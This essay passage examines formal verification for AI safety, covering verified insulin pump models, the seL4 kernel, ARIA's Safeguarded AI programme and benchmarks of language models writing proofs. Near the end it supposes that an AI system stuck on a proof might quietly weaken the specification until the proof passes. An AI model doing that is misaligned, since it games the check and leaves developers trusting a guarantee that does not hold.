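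The choice also affects what the AI can do, because a short dosing program can't use patterns that only a large network recognises. With a checker, the network can still use those patterns as long as each dose passes.

### A correct proof about the wrong world

Critics argue that proofs apply only to mathematical models, so they can't guarantee anything about the physical world. For example, exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin. If each unit lowers glucose by 4 after exercise, a patient who starts at 10 and receives 1.8 units from the pump drops to 2.8. The proof about the pump is still correct, but its model assumes that exercise doesn't change insulin sensitivity.

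Developers could allow for this by assuming that a unit lowers glucose by up to 6. The checker then permits at most 0.92 units at a reading of 10, half as much as before, and many patients would get too little. Self-driving cars have the same problem. If the world model includes every possible behaviour by other drivers, some of them can always cause a collision, so no car can be proved safe. The modeller has to exclude some behaviour or assign it a probability, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that judgement.

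A partial remedy is to monitor the assumptions during use and switch to a simple, verified backup when an assumption fails. This works well if the backup can take over in time. A robot arm can stop as soon as a sensor reading contradicts the model. An insulin pump can stop giving insulin, but it can't remove insulin it has already given.

The problem is harder in biology. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest known bacterial cells. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, which are much more complex. Even with a perfect model, a verifier would need measurements of the particular body, which nobody can make in enough detail.

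Defenders reply that they propose to prove something narrower, a property of the machine itself. For example, a DNA synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list needs a correct comparison program and tamper-resistant hardware, but no model of the body. That makes the proof feasible, but it gives no protection against a new pathogen that isn't on the list. The critics are still right about the broader claim, so the value of such a proof depends on how much of the danger the narrower one covers.

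Even verifying a device driver requires a model of the physical device. In a talk listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Liam Murphy points out that device datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, so his group derives its specifications from the devices' circuit designs instead. This removes one source of error, though a manufactured chip can still differ from its design.

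Another objection is that the owner of a machine can't tell whether a proof is about that machine. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer that runs it. *Remote attestation* partly answers this objection. A chip measures the software that the computer loads and signs the measurement with a secret key, so a distant user can check it against the verified version. A team at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, is adding this to seL4. The user must still trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine.

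### Stating the property

A pump that never gives insulin meets the specification that glucose never falls below 4, but it would harm the patient. Developers might therefore add a requirement that a dose must bring glucose down to 10 or less. At a reading of 16, the real level may be as high as 16.5 and each unit may lower it by only 1, so this requires at least 6.5 units. The first requirement allows at most 3.83, so no dose satisfies both. A verifier can detect this conflict, but somebody has to make the medical decision about which requirement to weaken.

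People know how to write down the requirements in this example, but not for many of the tasks they give to neural networks. Galois' *Formal methods + AI* uses the example of a network that recognises stop signs. To verify that the network never mistakes a stop sign for a tree, someone would have to define which arrays of pixel values show a stop sign. Engineers use machine learning for this task because nobody has such a definition. A labelled set of photographs can't replace the definition, because it covers only those photographs.

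One way round this is to specify the whole system instead of the network. Suppose a car must never hit an object in its lane. At 50 kilometres an hour, with half a second to react and firm braking, it needs about 21 metres to stop. The camera system therefore has to detect any object by the time it is 21 metres away, but it doesn't have to tell a stroller from a shopping trolley, which makes the requirement much simpler. Relating objects on a road to the pixels that a camera records is still a problem.

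Words such as "harm" and "misinformation" are even harder to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it with a false date, so a definition of misinformation cannot depend on the photograph alone. A definition that includes the photograph's effect on readers needs a model of what they believe.

seL4 had the advantage of a subject that engineers understand well, and its specification was still a serious piece of work, with about 4,900 lines. To gain confidence in it, the researchers proved that it enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. They also run tests to find out whether the specified behaviour is what the developers intended. Heiser notes that no proof can establish that a specification has every property people expect, because the expectations are informal.

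Machine learning also makes it harder to divide a proof into parts, because every part needs a specification. If the car's camera system has no specification, the proof about the brakes can't assume anything about the camera system's output. A network that keeps learning after its release adds the difficulties of a self-modifying system.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has been Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the UK government. The original plan had separate strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The machine learning strand, Technical Area 2, was meant to produce a general-purpose method for building AI with quantitative guarantees.

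ARIA cancelled this strand while it was still choosing whom to fund. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) describes how the programme's leaders decided to stop the selection and widen the work on tools. The tools, originally for systems that control physical equipment, are now also for verifying software and hardware in general. ARIA's *Funded projects* attributes the cancellation to a strategic pivot, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the pivot as a response to rapid progress in frontier AI. Since May 2026, the programme has concentrated on tools and their use in cybersecurity.

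ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that groups of AI agents would use to produce formally verified software and other artefacts. ARIA is still building the toolkit and was accepting funding applications until 1 July 2026. The programme has shifted its effort from verifying the network to verifying the programs the network writes, where verification has a better record. In doing so, it has set aside its most ambitious aim, a general-purpose AI system with a guarantee about its effects on the world.

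### Proofs written by AI

As with a model checker's certificates, nobody has to trust the AI system that writes a proof, only the program that checks it. Isabelle's proof checker is small, and Klein and colleagues estimate that an independent checker would take a few hundred lines of code. If AI had written all of seL4's proofs with negligible human effort, the project would have needed about 2.5 person-years instead of 22.5.

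Two benchmarks from 2025 measured how well language models can prove small programs correct. *A benchmark for vericoding*, by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, contains 12,504 formal specifications, and models had to write a program for each one and prove that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. In Dafny, an automated solver does much of the proving, while Lean, a proof assistant, needs more detailed arguments. When models were given the program and had to supply only the proof, the success rate in Dafny rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

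Ye, Yan and colleagues tested specification writing and proof writing separately in *VERINA*, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote a correct specification for about half of the tasks and a complete proof for fewer than one in twenty. A proof checker catches every failed proof, but it accepts a correct proof of a wrong specification.

Newer models are considerably stronger, so these percentages probably understate what AI can do now. They also come from short exercises. In a kernel, an invariant about one data structure has to hold after every operation in the program, which is why one small change to seL4 took a person-year. We can't infer from a high success rate on separate exercises how well an AI system would handle that.

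ARIA's thesis cites a different result as a sign of what is possible. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a task that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The toolkit has more code than seL4, but the task was programming, not proof. The original toolkit also defined what the new one had to do, whereas most new software has no existing version to copy.

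Researchers are starting to use AI agents on systems that run on seL4. In another of the 2026 summit talks, John Hatcliff describes agents that write component models, code, tests and proofs in a framework called HAMR. At fixed points in the framework, people specify the properties, check them and audit the results. This division of labour fits the evidence, since it gives the agents only the work that a checker can verify.

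People may find it harder to get the specification right once they no longer write the proofs. The seL4 team found about 250 faults in its own design while trying to prove it correct. An AI system that gets stuck on a proof might report such a fault, or it might weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. Developers can prevent the weakening by not letting the system edit the specification, but then they need another way to learn that the specification is wrong.

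Easier proof search also helps less with verifying neural networks than with verifying programs. A human or machine programmer can rewrite a program until it has a short proof, but a trained network may not have one. Developers can retrain the network to make verification easier, as with the robot controller trained on whole sets of states, or have it write a program and verify the program instead.
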